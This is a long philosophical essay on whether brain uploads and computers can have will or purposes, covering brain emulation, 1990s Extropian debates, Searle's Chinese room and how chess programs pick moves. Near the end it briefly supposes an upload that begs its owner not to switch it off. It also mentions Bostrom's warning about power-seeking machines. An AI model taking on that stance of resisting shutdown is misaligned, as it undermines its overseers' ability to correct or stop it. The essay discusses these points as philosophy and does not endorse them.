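# Will and purposeful thinking in uploads and intelligent machines

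## What an upload is, and four things that "will" can mean

An upload is a mind that runs on a computer and is copied in detail from a particular person's brain. Nobody has made one, but philosophers, neuroscientists and futurists have discussed for decades what such a mind would be like. One worry about its will is that the copy might remember and reason as the original person did but have no wish to do anything. This worry often comes with the idea that purposeful, strategic thinking is what separates people from computers. Chess programs are the usual test of that idea, because they play as if they had aims and plans although every step they take is arithmetic.

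### How brain emulation would work

Brain emulation is the proposed way to make an upload. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) divides the work into scanning, interpretation and simulation. In the most discussed version, technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice under an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses where neurons meet, and estimates the numbers that a working model needs. A computer runs the model, updating the state of each part from moment to moment, while a robotic or simulated body supplies sensations and carries out movements.

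This version destroys the brain. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, described two others. In gradual uploading, tiny devices learn to imitate neurons and replace them one at a time. Nondestructive uploading would need brain imaging far finer than any expected at the time.

None of these methods requires anyone to understand how the brain thinks. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) compared uploading to porting software, which means moving a program to a new type of machine. He pointed out that a programmer can port a program without understanding it if she understands the language it is written in. For a brain, that language is the behaviour of cells and synapses. So nobody would have to locate a person's motivation and write it into code. If the cells together produce motivation, a complete enough copy would have it too. An incomplete copy might lack it, and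 the engineers might not know until they ran it.

The word "emulation" carries a definite promise here. Sandberg and Bostrom described a system by its state x, a rule f that turns the present state and the inputs I into the next state, and a rule g that turns the state into outputs:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from a matching state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first only if it also follows the same internal rule f, apart from a relabelling of the states. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so we can't expect a model to match one exactly over time. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested a less strict test, which requires the model's errors to stay smaller than the brain's own noise.

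*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model can reproduce the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent one. An emulation would either find the memory or report that there is none. The same applies to will. A diary model can produce the sentence "I must get out into the garden today" because the diarist often wrote it, even if nothing in the model corresponds to the restlessness that once sent the diarist outdoors.

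So far, complete wiring maps, called connectomes, exist only for small animals, such as a worm and the fruit fly. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest piece of human brain mapped down to the synapses is about one cubic millimetre, and that people have fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a January 2026 essay, calls a running human brain plausible within the next few decades, but not within the next few years.

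Turning a map of the fly's brain into a running model takes a lot of guesswork. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, describes how a group at Berkeley built a model from the map, which has 139,255 neurons and some 50 million synapses. Each model neuron collects current, fires at a threshold and resets. All of them share one threshold because nobody can measure it cell by cell. When the researchers fed current into the neurons that sense sugar, the activity spread to a motor neuron that extends the proboscis, as happens when a real fly tastes syrup. Experiments on living flies confirmed some of the model's other predictions and contradicted some. The sugar result is a response to stimulation, and it doesn't show whether such a model would ever search for food by itself.

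In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems showed a virtual fly that walks, cleans its head and feeds, controlled by a model based on the connectome. The company announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly, and the press began to write about uploading consciousness. *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the technical account that the company published within days, made a smaller claim, calling the fly a work in progress and a first step. Two weeks later, the neuroscience news site The Transmitter reported, the biologist Bing Brunton and her team connected a network based on a worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body and trained it until it could move the body, even though worms have no legs. Training can evidently supply lifelike movement that the original brain never produced, so lifelike behaviour in an upload would be weak evidence that the behaviour came from the person.

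### Four senses of "will"

People use "will" for at least four different capacities. A healthy adult usually has all of them, which is why people use one word for them.

Drive is the capacity to start acting without an outside prompt. A retired man might sit in his chair all morning unless the telephone rings. When his daughter calls and asks him to work out the train journey to her house, he compares connections, allows for the tight change at the junction and finds the cheaper fare. He can plan well, but he has very little drive. A two-year-old who gets up at six and opens every cupboard, without thinking about what might fall out, has plenty of drive but plans very little.

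Planning means choosing an action because of the future one expects it to bring about. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses nearly this definition in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), where a planner uses a model of how actions lead to outcomes to select actions whose outcomes rate highly by its criteria. Arranging a trip from New York to San Francisco is planning. Pulling a hand from a hot stove is useful but isn't planning, because the nervous system is following something close to a fixed rule of "if hot, then withdraw". Carlsmith concedes that the line is blurry, since any complex thought consists of many simple steps of that kind. He also notes that a system may plan once someone has given it a task but have no objectives between tasks.

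Own ends are outcomes that matter to the system itself, as opposed to targets that only its makers or users care about. A wedding planner may spend a year on a stranger's wedding and foresee every problem with the caterers, even though the outcome matters to her only for her fee and reputation. She still has ends of her own in the rest of her life. Some people suspect that computers have none, and that every target they work towards belongs to somebody else.

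Free choice means having several possible actions and controlling which one is taken. A prisoner who longs to go home has an end of his own, and may also have drive and a plan, but he has no free choice about leaving while the door is locked. A shopper facing two identical tins of soup has free choice between them but no end that favours either. People have long disputed whether anyone has free choice if physical causes settle every event, and the dispute applies to brains as much as to computers.

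All four senses of "will" require more than goal-directed behaviour, which only has to tend towards one outcome and adjust when circumstances change. A thermostat does this, but Carlsmith does not count thermostats as planners.

### The two claims, and what "fatal" can mean

The claim about uploads is that an upload without will would be fatally flawed. The claim about computers is that they differ from humans in lacking purposeful thinking. "Purposeful thinking" covers both planning and having ends of one's own, so the meaning of the second claim depends on which one the speaker has in mind.

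An upload is a program on a computer, so if no computer of any kind can think purposefully, no upload can have a will in that sense, however good the scan. If the claim about computers covers only the machines people have built so far, nothing follows for uploads, which would be a new sort of program. If the claim about computers is false, the claim about uploads may still be true. Machines in general might be capable of will, but a particular copy might lack it because the scan missed something. A chess program that really plans would therefore count against the claim about computers but provide almost no evidence about uploads.

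Sandberg and Bostrom assume that a computer can in principle calculate everything the brain does, or at least everything that affects behaviour. If so, an accurate upload would act as the original did. Hanson concluded that the upload must behave just as if it feels. By the same reasoning, it must behave as if it has purposes, booking trains, bearing grudges and playing chess to win. Someone who holds that no computer has purposes must then either reject the assumption or maintain that the upload shows every outward sign of purpose without having any.

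Chalmers argues against a view similar to that last position, that an accurate upload would lack consciousness. Suppose surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with perfect artificial substitutes, and the person's behaviour never changes. Consciousness must then vanish when a single neuron is replaced, fade without the person noticing, or remain throughout. Chalmers finds only the last believable. One could make the same argument about own ends. However, the argument depends on perfect substitutes, so it doesn't apply to uploads from flawed scans, which the claim about uploads mostly concerns.

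"Fatally flawed" is ambiguous. It can mean that the program runs and the model neurons fire, but the upload does nothing except wait for instructions. Such an upload would not be what Sandberg and Bostrom call a species-generic emulation, which has to produce the full range of human behaviour and learning.

Failure can also mean that the upload is not the person who was copied. For example, the upload of a restless, ambitious woman might be active but so placid that her friends do not recognise her. Will matters to this kind of failure because it makes up so much of a person's character. But it has no bearing on a stricter question of identity. If the original brain survives the scan, there are two people with the same memories and ambitions, and Chalmers thinks it natural to say that the biological one is the original and the digital one a copy. On that view, the upload is a different person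 even if its will was copied perfectly.

In the remaining sense, an upload lacks will if its life is worth nothing to it. Hanson guessed that brain models that are not quite good enough, and get details such as the hormonal regulation of emotions wrong, would mostly go mad or attempt suicide. He made the remark in passing and gave no evidence, but the failure he describes is a separate kind, because an upload that attempts suicide is still acting and may well be the same person as the original, while one that does nothing could be perfectly content.

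### How a chess program picks a move

Chess programs are useful here because anyone can inspect the whole procedure. A classical program has two main parts, search and an evaluation function. In search, the program examines possible moves, the opponent's replies, and further moves after those before it chooses. The evaluation function scores the position at the end of each sequence of moves by how good it is for one side. A crude one just adds up the values of the pieces, with a pawn worth 1 and a queen worth 9.

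Suppose that the program has three moves, that the opponent has two replies to each, and that positive numbers favour the program.

| Program's move | Value after each possible reply | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3 or −5 | −5 |
| B | +1 or +2 | +1 |
| C | −4 or −6 | −6 |

The best position anywhere in the table is the +3 behind move A. The program will not get it, because the opponent chooses the reply and will choose the one that leads to −5. So the program gives each move the value of its worst case and plays the move whose worst case is highest:

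max { min(+3, −5), min(+1, +2), min(−4, −6) } = max { −5, +1, −6 } = +1

The program plays B. A spectator might say that it saw the trap behind A and settled for a small, safe advantage, and this would correctly predict its play. Real programs look many moves further ahead, but they use the same principle. They take the lowest value where the opponent is to move and the highest where the program is to move.

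The numbers come from the evaluation function, and the programmers decide what it rewards. If they make the program prefer low values while the opponent still plays to win, the same search over the same tree picks C, the move that loses fastest. The program looks ahead as carefully as before, and nothing in the search procedure prevents the programmers from changing its target.

A policy, by contrast, is a rule or trained network that goes straight from a situation to an action. Given the same position, it outputs B without examining any replies. It may do so because its makers trained it on millions of positions in which strong players or searching programs had made good choices, so that moves like A now score badly. Both kinds of program play the same move, so a spectator cannot tell from the move alone which kind made it.

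Many systems fall somewhere between the two. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games, combines a trained network with search, and Carlsmith counts it as a planner. He is less sure about AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft. It uses flexible strategies over long stretches of play, but he thinks it is unclear how far it represents the later consequences of its actions when it chooses them.

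## The view that an upload without will would be a failure

Much of the early worry about the will of uploads came from people who hoped to become uploads. In the 1990s they discussed it on the mailing list of the Extropians, a movement that looked to technology to free people from ageing, death and other biological limits. The computer scientist Nick Szabo developed the worry in a short essay and named it "phantom motivation". The essay is undated, but he signed it with an e-mail address he was using on the list in July 1993, so he probably wrote it around then.

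### Szabo on phantom motivation

Szabo begins with the parts of the body that a copy may leave out. An upload needs the neurons and the chemicals that pass signals between them, but a person's appetites and moods also depend on the pituitary gland, the pancreas, the gut, and the testes or ovaries. Nobody can say which physical details are irrelevant to psychology. Szabo thought that an upload with the neurons but not the hormones might have 90 per cent of the person's identity or 10 per cent.

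He then points out that the hormones direct much of ordinary life. Most people, though proud of their intellect, spend most of their time eating, sleeping and seeking sex. Even a very intellectual person might be lost if these motives stopped all at once. A mathematician, for instance, may work hard in the morning because she is looking forward to lunch, and harder in the afternoon because she wants to impress someone. Without such feelings, she could still prove theorems but might see no reason to.

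The upload may end up with no motivation. Szabo asks why it would bother to add to its memory, look for better algorithms or explore the universe, and why it would not kill itself or hide in an archive until the universe ends. Without motives, it would have no clear reason for or against any of these. He says an abstract belief that exploring is worthwhile would not be enough, because people who do such things hunger for them and fall in love with them.

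In this argument, the upload loses its own goals and its drive along with them. It may still plan as well as ever, but that can't make up for the loss, because a planner needs some outcome to plan for.

In August 1999, two members of the Extropians list argued about whether any intelligent being would want to stay alive. Den Otter (1999), in *Re: IA vs. AI*, held that only emotions motivate anyone, that logic is a tool, and that survival matters because the dead feel no pleasure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted to build an artificial intelligence rather than wait for uploading, replied that survival serves most goals but not all, since someone who wants to maximise human pleasure might sensibly die for it. They agreed on little else, but both treated survival as a means to something further. If they were right, an upload with no ends has no reason to go on existing, and Szabo's question about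 suicide is fair.

The comparison in Szabo's title phrase partly weakens his case. People with a phantom limb feel pain or other sensations in a lost arm or leg because the brain goes on representing it. A copied brain might likewise go on wanting dinner with no stomach to fill. That upload would have plenty of motivation but no way to satisfy it, which is a different problem from having no motivation. Szabo's essay doesn't settle which is more likely. The answer depends on how much of hunger or ambition lies in the brain's wiring, and how much requires ongoing input from the body or from neuromodulators such as dopamine.

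### Why not simulate the glands as well?

Engineers could try to copy the hormones too, but Szabo thought an upload might not be able to afford to run them. He expected uploads to compete with trading programs, software that evolves by itself, and older, more experienced uploads. An upload that spent its computing time on simulated glands, landscapes and old sexual fantasies might go bankrupt, then end up in a museum archive or merged into other minds. Even if the technology could preserve every old desire, competition might force uploads to replace them with ones that helped them survive.

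Szabo gave no figures for the resources needed, and simulating hormones may take little computation. Many hormones spread through the whole bloodstream and change over minutes or hours, so a program might represent their levels with far fewer numbers than it needs for the neurons. The upload's time could matter more. An upload that enjoys a two-hour simulated dinner every evening has two fewer hours a day for other activities than a rival that doesn't eat, even if simulating the dinner takes little computation.

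Szabo proposed that people retrain their desires before they upload, so that the change is less sudden. They would learn to enjoy good code or a good business deal as they now enjoy music and cooking. They would also attach sexual feeling to learning or to a growing bank balance, and he thought monks might offer a partial precedent for this. In the upload, software would link hunger and taste to memory, processing time and electric power instead of fats and proteins. People could measure their progress by counting the hours a day they still spent on goals useless to an upload. Szabo admitted that finding suitable new objects of desire might not be easy.

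This plan has a gap, because retraining changes what a person wants but not the body she wants it with. If a programmer learns to lust after elegant code, and lust depends on hormones that the scan misses, her upload will lose the new desire along with the old ones. Retraining helps only if the brain's wiring can sustain the new desire by itself, or if engineers supply the missing chemistry in some form. His proposal to link hunger to new resources in software depends on the second condition. Somebody would have to understand hunger well enough to rebuild it, but brain emulation was attractive because nobody would have to understand such things.

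### Emotion and the rest of the body

John Filiss, a critic who had no wish to be uploaded, expressed a similar worry in his essay *Uploading*, which appeared on the website primitivism.com. The essay is also undated, but it cites works from 1994, and an online library copied it from the site in January 2011. Filiss writes of 2010 as still to come, which suggests a date early in that period.

Filiss mainly objects that a copy of a person is never that person, but his separate point about emotion would matter even to someone who rejected that objection. He sees no reason why machines could not be intelligent by the most demanding definition, and he thinks copies of people with their memories are "not impossible". But he says emotions seem to well up throughout the body, involving breathing, heart rate, hormones and muscles as well as the brain. He therefore doubts that a copy of the neurons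 would feel as a human does, or feel anything. Because he thinks emotions give life its meaning, he would rather live for one day with the capacity for joy than exist forever as a "feelingless processor of data".

He also complained that discussions of uploading almost completely ignored emotion. That was a little unfair to Hanson, whose article he cites, because Hanson's warning about suicidal brain models concerned emotion.

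Extropians disputed the idea that an upload would have no body. In *Re: Upload motivations*, Eric Watt Forste (1997) objected to fellow Extropians who seemed to want uploading because they disliked physical things. Every computation is a physical process, he wrote, so uploading exchanges one physical body for another, and he could not coherently imagine existing without one. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Wertheim on extropians*, quoted the writer Damien Broderick, who argued that uploaded life would feel disembodied only if the people who did the uploading had no understanding of how thought depends on the senses.

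These replies show that an upload need not be a naked brain, but they don't fully answer Filiss. A robot body with cameras and hands may still have nothing like a pounding heart or a tight stomach. To answer him, engineers would have to reproduce the signals the body's interior sends to the brain. Filiss says this seems far harder than copying mental functions, but he doesn't explain why a computer could not calculate those signals when it can calculate the rest.

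Some bodily signals may also be a nuisance. Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote the main technical study of brain emulation, wrote in *Re: PHIL: Cybergnosticism* (January 1997) that he would like to work without hunger, itches or the need to change position. He imagined looking after web pages for several days without a break and then taking a "delightful vacation in corporeality". But he did not want to lose all bodily sensation. People process signals from the body even in their sleep, and he expected that having none would be disturbing and bad for work.

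Sandberg's wish raises a difficulty for Szabo, because Sandberg treats hunger as an interruption. A man absorbed in a crossword stops when he gets hungry, and if he never got hungry he might well finish it. But Sandberg imagines carrying on until he finishes the job or gets bored, so he assumes he would still find things interesting or tedious, which is what Szabo doubts. If interest depends on the body's chemistry, engineers can't simply remove the distractions and expect the concentration to remain.

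### Is human motivation simple?

In July 1997 Brent Allsop, another member of the list, wrote that programmers have to build a computer's motivation laboriously, whereas the way people represent things gives them motives that are simple, direct, intrinsic, natural and much more robust. If he was right, a program without these representations could have only the motives that somebody had written into it.

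Carl Feynman (1997), in *Re: Uploading*, answered the same day that human motivation is neither simple nor direct. Producing it takes some thirty thousand genes, by his count, and thousands of hours of experience in the world. Even the smallest human action takes millions of neuron firings, in a network at least dozens of levels deep. Motives seem simple because the conscious mind has only a very simple model of what the rest of the mind is doing. A woman who gets up to make tea notices that she wants tea, but not the mental processes behind the wish. Feynman did accept that human motives are intrinsic, natural and robust. He said that evolution is a more robust designer than people are because it has made so many more mistakes.

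If Feynman is right, Allsop's contrast between people and computers would not apply to a complete copy of a brain. But Feynman also calls introspection "profoundly deceptive", so engineers deciding what a scan could leave out would learn little from asking people what motivates them, and an upload's account of its own motives would be no more reliable.

Small errors in the copy might do little harm, because human motives are robust. People keep their motives through fevers, poor sleep and the loss of many neurons. But evolution made those motives robust against the kinds of damage that our ancestors met and survived, and an upload without a simulated bloodstream would face a change that none of them did.

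### Hanson's argument from copying

Szabo commented on a draft of Hanson's March 1994 article, which makes a much more cheerful argument. Hanson argues that even if some uploads did not want to live, those that did would soon outnumber them.

His example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, which would have her skills and could start earning at once. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living on the wages it could expect, perhaps even if the copy had to repay a loan for its own brain and body. But each new copy competes for the same work, so wages fall. Uploads who value life only when it is comfortable soon refuse to make more copies, while those who would be glad to be alive even when poor and overworked keep making them. Copies inherit the original's values almost exactly, much more reliably than children inherit their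 parents', so the population fills up with uploads who "value life even when life is hard".

The process could be quick. Suppose engineers make a hundred uploads, and ninety-nine sit idle while one is eager to live and multiply. If she and her copies double in number every month, there will be 128 of them after seven months, enough to outnumber the idle ones. Hanson expected investors to speed up the process by looking for such people from the start, because they would be the most likely to repay their loans.

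Hanson's argument only partly answers Szabo. Selection needs at least one upload with a will to begin with. If every scan leaves out the same hormones, all hundred uploads sit idle, and copying them produces more idle uploads. The argument also concerns populations, so it offers little reassurance to a person whose own upload is one of the ninety-nine without a will.

The outcome also depends on who decides whether to copy an upload. Hanson's lawyer decides for herself, so her appetite for life affects how many copies there are. An owner who could copy her without asking might prefer a version that drafted contracts when told to and never started anything on its own. Hanson warned that pirates might steal an upload and force millions of copies to work as slaves, and he advised against treating uploads as property.

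He agreed with Szabo about the pressure of competition. He thought it would remove pleasures that did not help an upload be productive in the long run, and in time even the wish for children, though he expected that wish to be among the hardest to change. Successful uploads would want to live, but they might want few of the other things people want now.

### Test copies without free will

In the 1999 debate about survival, den Otter suggested deliberately making uploads without will. He and Yudkowsky were discussing whether a person could test mental improvements on copies of himself, and Yudkowsky asked whether the copies would mind being killed afterwards. Den Otter answered that one could perhaps adjust them so that they lacked "free will" but remained useful as test subjects. Alternatively, the original could merge with the successful copies, and then nobody would die. He added that a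 copy who objected could do little about it, because the original would run faster and control the test.

Although he wrote "free will", that last remark means that the copy would have very little free choice in any case. The adjustment would have to remove its wish to go on living, which is one of the copy's own goals. Den Otter sees the missing will as a convenience for the original alone.

The plan has a practical flaw even for him. Someone considering a change to his own brain needs to know whether it will damage his motivation, and a copy that has already lost part of its motivation is a poor subject for testing that.

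### Which failure each argument supports

Szabo's argument mainly supports the first meaning of "fatal", in which the upload runs but does nothing. It gives less support to the claim that the upload's life would be worth nothing to it, since an upload without desires would not suffer from unfulfilled ones. His remedy risks the failure of identity. If a man spends ten years learning to prefer code to music and profit to sex, his upload may be active and successful, but his friends may not recognise him.

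Filiss's argument about emotion supports the third meaning, that the life would have no value for the upload living it. He gives no reason to think that an upload without feelings would be idle, and he expects uploads to be enormously valuable to businesses. Sandberg fears an upload that works badly and is disturbed by the silence of its body. It would fail in the same sense, though it would suffer, while Filiss's upload would feel nothing.

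Feynman's answer to Allsop does not by itself support any of the three, because a fault in a complicated mechanism could produce any of them. If a few early uploads work properly, Hanson's selection argument weakens the first and third as predictions about a whole population of uploads. It does not rule out the second, because an upload whose values drifted towards whatever paid best could flourish while becoming less like the person who was scanned. In den Otter's proposal, the lack of will is not a failure for the person who orders the copy, though it helps him kill the copy when the test is over.

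## The view that computers calculate but have no purposes

Szabo and Filiss feared that a mind might lose its purposes when copied into a computer. Others hold that a computer can't have purposes, wherever its program came from. An essay in the Washington Examiner gives the popular version of this view. It describes Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as weighing some 36 billion outcomes in an average three-minute turn, and concludes that computers do not reason or think but "simply calculate".

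Deep Blue did calculate, but that alone does little to show that it had no purposes. Described at a similar level of detail, a brain only moves charged particles through membranes, yet people have purposes. Anyone who holds this view has to say what having a purpose requires beyond calculation, and its main defenders give different answers.

### Symbols that mean nothing to the machine

The American philosopher John Searle argued in The New York Review of Books in April 1999 that only Kasparov was playing chess when he faced IBM's computer Deep Blue. Searle was reviewing a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected people to move their minds onto computers within decades. He wrote that Deep Blue's programmers use symbols to represent pieces and moves, but the machine doesn't know what the symbols represent, and they could just as well stand for dance steps. Kasparov, in Searle's account,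 was looking at a board, planning a strategy and no doubt thinking about what defeat would mean. Searle concluded that Kasparov's real opponents were IBM's engineers and programmers.

Searle supports this with a thought experiment. A man who has never learnt chess sits in a locked room. People pass him slips of paper with marks on them, and he looks the marks up in a rule book and passes other marks out. If the book is good enough, he wins games. He still understands nothing about chess, and Searle argues that a computer can't understand it merely by following the same rules. The man may have other desires, but he isn't trying to checkmate anyone, because he doesn't know there is a king.

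This is a variation on Searle's Chinese room, in which the marks are Chinese writing and the man's replies look like those of a native speaker. In the version Searle published in Scientific American in 1990, the man receives a slip with a question about his favourite colour, and he hands out marks that mean his favourite is blue but he also likes green a lot. He doesn't know that he has expressed a preference, and his real favourite may be red.

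Both stories rest on a distinction between things that exist whatever anyone thinks, such as mountains, and things that depend on people's attitudes, such as money. Searle places a chess computer's intelligence in the second group. In a 2014 reply to the philosopher Luciano Floridi in The New York Review of Books, he said the same of the information in computers, comparing it to the information in books and temperature gauges. On this view, Deep Blue has no more purpose of its own than a railway timetable does. A spectator may predict its moves by supposing that it wants to win, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls taking the intentional stance, but for Searle that want is only part of how the spectator describes the machine.

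In his 2014 essay *What Your Computer Can't Know*, Searle applied the argument to motivation. Nick Bostrom had warned in *Superintelligence* that very capable machines might destroy humanity. Searle replied that a motive has to be conscious to be real, and that "the machinery has no beliefs, desires, and motivations". Bill Hibbard objected in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014) that the danger lies in what a machine does, whatever goes on inside it. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, made much the same reply in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). They may well be right about the danger, but a machine could be dangerous without having ends of its own, so their point doesn't refute Searle's claim about motives.

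A contributor to *Searle vs Bostrom*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out a weakness in Searle's 2014 essay, which compares human thinking with a laptop's spell-checker. The two obviously differ, but that doesn't show that no computer could ever have a motive.

The oldest objection to the Chinese room is that the man is only one part of it. Kurzweil raised this in a letter to The New York Review of Books in May 1999, saying that he understands English although none of his neurons do. Searle answered that the whole computer, like the man, has no way to get from symbols to their meanings. Paul Almond put the objection to him again in the interview *John Searle* (2009). Searle replied that if the man memorised the entire program and worked in an open field, everything in the system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Almond suggested that the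 man's brain might then be running a second mind that does, and Searle called the idea desperate. But a brain does many things its owner is unaware of, such as keeping him upright, so the man's failure to understand Chinese is only weak evidence that nothing in his brain understands it.

### Having something at stake

The American philosopher John Haugeland also doubted that computers have purposes, but he thought Searle's argument was beside the point. He told Costas Pagondiotis, in *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (2006), that nobody had ever suggested the processor by itself would understand Chinese. He was also willing to say that a chess machine reasons. *Semantic engines* (Haugeland, 1981) uses the chess machine to show why the computer theory of mind is attractive. The machine follows sensible rules of thumb without a little person inside to apply them, whose own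 thinking would then need explaining.

He thought computers lacked concern. *The Prospects for AI*, a set of lecture notes from Lancaster University, quotes him as saying that computers "don't give a damn". On this view, they have no sense of self, so no experience can enlarge or diminish them.

Haugeland thought that understanding, and not only motivation, depends on caring. In his view, a thought is about something only if that thing can show the thought to be wrong and somebody cares when it does. Suppose a chemist's theory predicts that a liquid will boil at 80 degrees, and it boils at 95. She checks the thermometer, repeats the experiment and looks for impurities. Someone who didn't care about the mismatch would not be doing science. If years of effort fail to remove it, she may have to give up the theory she has built her career on, and Haugeland considered the readiness to do that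 a deeper kind of responsibility. A computer can print a warning when two numbers differ, but he thought that nothing is at stake for the computer when they do.

*Semantic engines* also helps explain why a machine can play chess well without caring. Chess is a formal game, meaning that nothing outside its pieces, positions and moves affects it. Haugeland lists the weather, the economy and whether the building is on fire among the things that don't count. A chess program would keep comparing moves during a fire that would make a human player leave the board.

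It is hard to say what caring consists of. If it has to be a feeling, Haugeland's argument depends on something like Searle's claim about consciousness after all. If it means protecting something, noticing threats to it and changing course when they appear, engineers could build much of it into a machine. *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* notes the irony that people used to deny that animals had minds because animals can't do mathematics, and now deny that machines have minds because machines lack the emotions and senses that animals have. This is a reason to be wary of a test that happens to exclude whatever group is currently in question, though emotion may still be a better test of having purposes than mathematics was.

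### Seeing what matters

Haugeland took much of his approach from Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who attacked the claims of AI researchers in a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Dreyfus argued that a skilled chess player first sees that, say, the black king looks exposed and then works out a few lines of attack, while a program has to go through moves that she never considers. Her skill is more like riding a bicycle than following a list of instructions.

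Haugeland illustrated the general problem for programs with a sentence that Yehoshua Bar-Hillel proposed in 1960, "The box was in the pen." A human translator takes the pen to be a playpen, because a box wouldn't fit inside a fountain pen. A program might have the sizes of boxes and of both kinds of pen on file, but it would also have thousands of other facts about them, and it would have to identify size as the relevant one. If it tries combinations of facts, there are soon too many to check. And if the previous sentence mentions that someone is looking for a microfilm, the box may be tiny enough to fit inside a fountain pen.

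A chess program largely avoids this problem because everything that can matter to the game is on the board or in the rules. A fast enough machine can therefore make up for poor judgement by searching further. Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, mocked Dreyfus in a 1968 memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, which has a section headed "Computers Can't Play Chess" and, within it, another headed "Nor Can Dreyfus". Deep Blue later showed that a machine could beat the best player in the world by searching through possible moves, but it did not show that human players choose their moves this way.

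More recent programs are harder for Dreyfus to explain. A trained policy picks a move without counting through the alternatives, and AlphaZero's network directs its search towards promising moves. Language models now usually interpret sentences like Bar-Hillel's correctly without being given a rule about the sizes of pens. If "seeing what matters" means picking out the relevant features quickly, then machines do it too. Dreyfus's followers can reply that nothing in the position matters *to* the machine, but that reply relies on Haugeland's argument about caring.

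### Deciding and choosing

In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum thought that computers can decide but only people can choose, according to Nadin's (2017) summary in *"In folly ripe. In reason rotten"*. He did not rule out artificial intelligence, but he thought human intelligence included wisdom and compassion, which computers do not have.

A decision, in this sense, is the output of a calculation once somebody has settled what counts as a good result. Choosing requires judgement because it includes settling what counts as good. Suppose a woman has two job offers and puts the salaries, hours and train fares into a spreadsheet. Once she has given each a weight, the spreadsheet can calculate which job scores higher, but she has to judge for herself how much weight to give to living near her father, who is ill. She may realise what she thinks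 only when the job farther from him scores higher and she is disappointed.

Chess with a child shows the same difference. Lewis and Sarkadi (2023), in *Reflective Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a good adult player could beat most children every time, but that would be dull, and letting the child win wouldn't help either. So a parent may choose moves that show the child a new kind of position. Unlike a program that plays only for the best score, the parent has chosen what the game is for, drawing on patience, sympathy and a memory of earlier games.

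A programmer could write a rule that makes the machine favor instructive positions when its opponent is under ten. Choosing what the game is for would then be one more calculation. Weizenbaum's defenders can answer that the programmer chose the new rule and the machine again only decided. They can say the same about any further rule, so their case depends on where a machine's goals come from.

### Where a goal comes from

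Robin Hill, a computer scientist at the University of Wyoming, discussed this question in a post for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, in or after May 2022. She grants that programs have goals in the sense that programmers put them there. But she says that AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, does not "want" to win, although people talk as if it did. She attributes its play to the earlier will of the people who made it.

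Hill then looks for a place where a computer could have a will of its own. She uses the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which has a tape of symbols, a set of internal states and a table that fixes what it does for each state and symbol. A goal can be on the tape or be one of the states, but the model doesn't explain what wrote it on the tape or why the machine has that state. A random change to a symbol wouldn't count as willing, because willing is deliberate. She also rejects the idea that a will might emerge from complicated processing, because she holds that observers project emergent properties onto a system from outside. She presents the question of where a goal comes from as a puzzle for computer scientists and does not claim to have proved that machines can't want anything.

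Her point is easy to see if we change the sign of every value in the earlier three-move tree and leave the search unchanged.

| Program's move | Value after each possible reply | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| A | −3 or +5 | −3 |
| B | −1 or −2 | −2 |
| C | +4 or +6 | +4 |

max { min(−3, +5), min(−1, −2), min(+4, +6) } = max { −3, −2, +4 } = +4

As in the earlier example, reversing the target makes the program try to lose by playing C. Because the signs have changed for both sides, it also treats its opponent as trying to lose. Searle reported IBM's claim that Deep Blue's scoring function used about 8,000 factors, but the function combined them into a single number for each position, and one minus sign would have reversed that number.

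The aim of such a program is in one part, which can be replaced without changing the rest. A person's wish to win is harder to replace. Reversing Kasparov's would presumably require changing what he enjoyed about an attack, how he felt about his past defeats, and much of what he noticed on the board. People do sometimes play to lose, but usually because they want something else, such as to keep a child interested in the game.

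But an aim that is easy to replace may still be an aim. If a drug made a man crave foods that used to disgust him, he would really want them. The example of reversing a sign also fits classical programs better than trained ones. In a trained policy, the preference for good moves is spread over millions of numbers that training adjusted together, so changing one sign would not reverse it. Its makers would probably have to retrain it.

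A more general weakness of Hill's argument is that formal descriptions seldom include the origins of what they describe. Sandberg and Bostrom's equations for a brain also leave these out. The state x would include a woman's longing for the sea, and the rule f would give its effects, but neither would show that she grew up in a fishing town. To explain the longing, one has to look at her history. A machine's goals have a history too, so one has to explain why only some histories would make a goal one's own.

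### Would an exact copy of a brain have purposes?

All these arguments began with programs that people wrote or trained, but Searle's applies to an upload too. Almond asked him about a computer simulation of a brain that was accurate down to the molecules or atoms, and Searle answered that the level of detail makes no difference. Nobody carries an umbrella because a computer is simulating a rainstorm, and a simulated stomach cannot digest a pizza. He accepted that a machine could in principle behave exactly like a person and have no mental life. On his view, an upload that begged its owner not to switch it off would have no wish to stay on.

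The comparison with digestion is persuasive only if wanting resembles digesting. For some processes, a simulation does the same thing as the original. A computer that simulates a pocket calculator in every detail will give the right answer to 17 × 23, and most people would say that it has multiplied. Searle would reply that both machines multiply only because their users interpret them that way. His reply is consistent, but it assumes that wanting is a physical product like digestive juice, which defenders of uploads deny.

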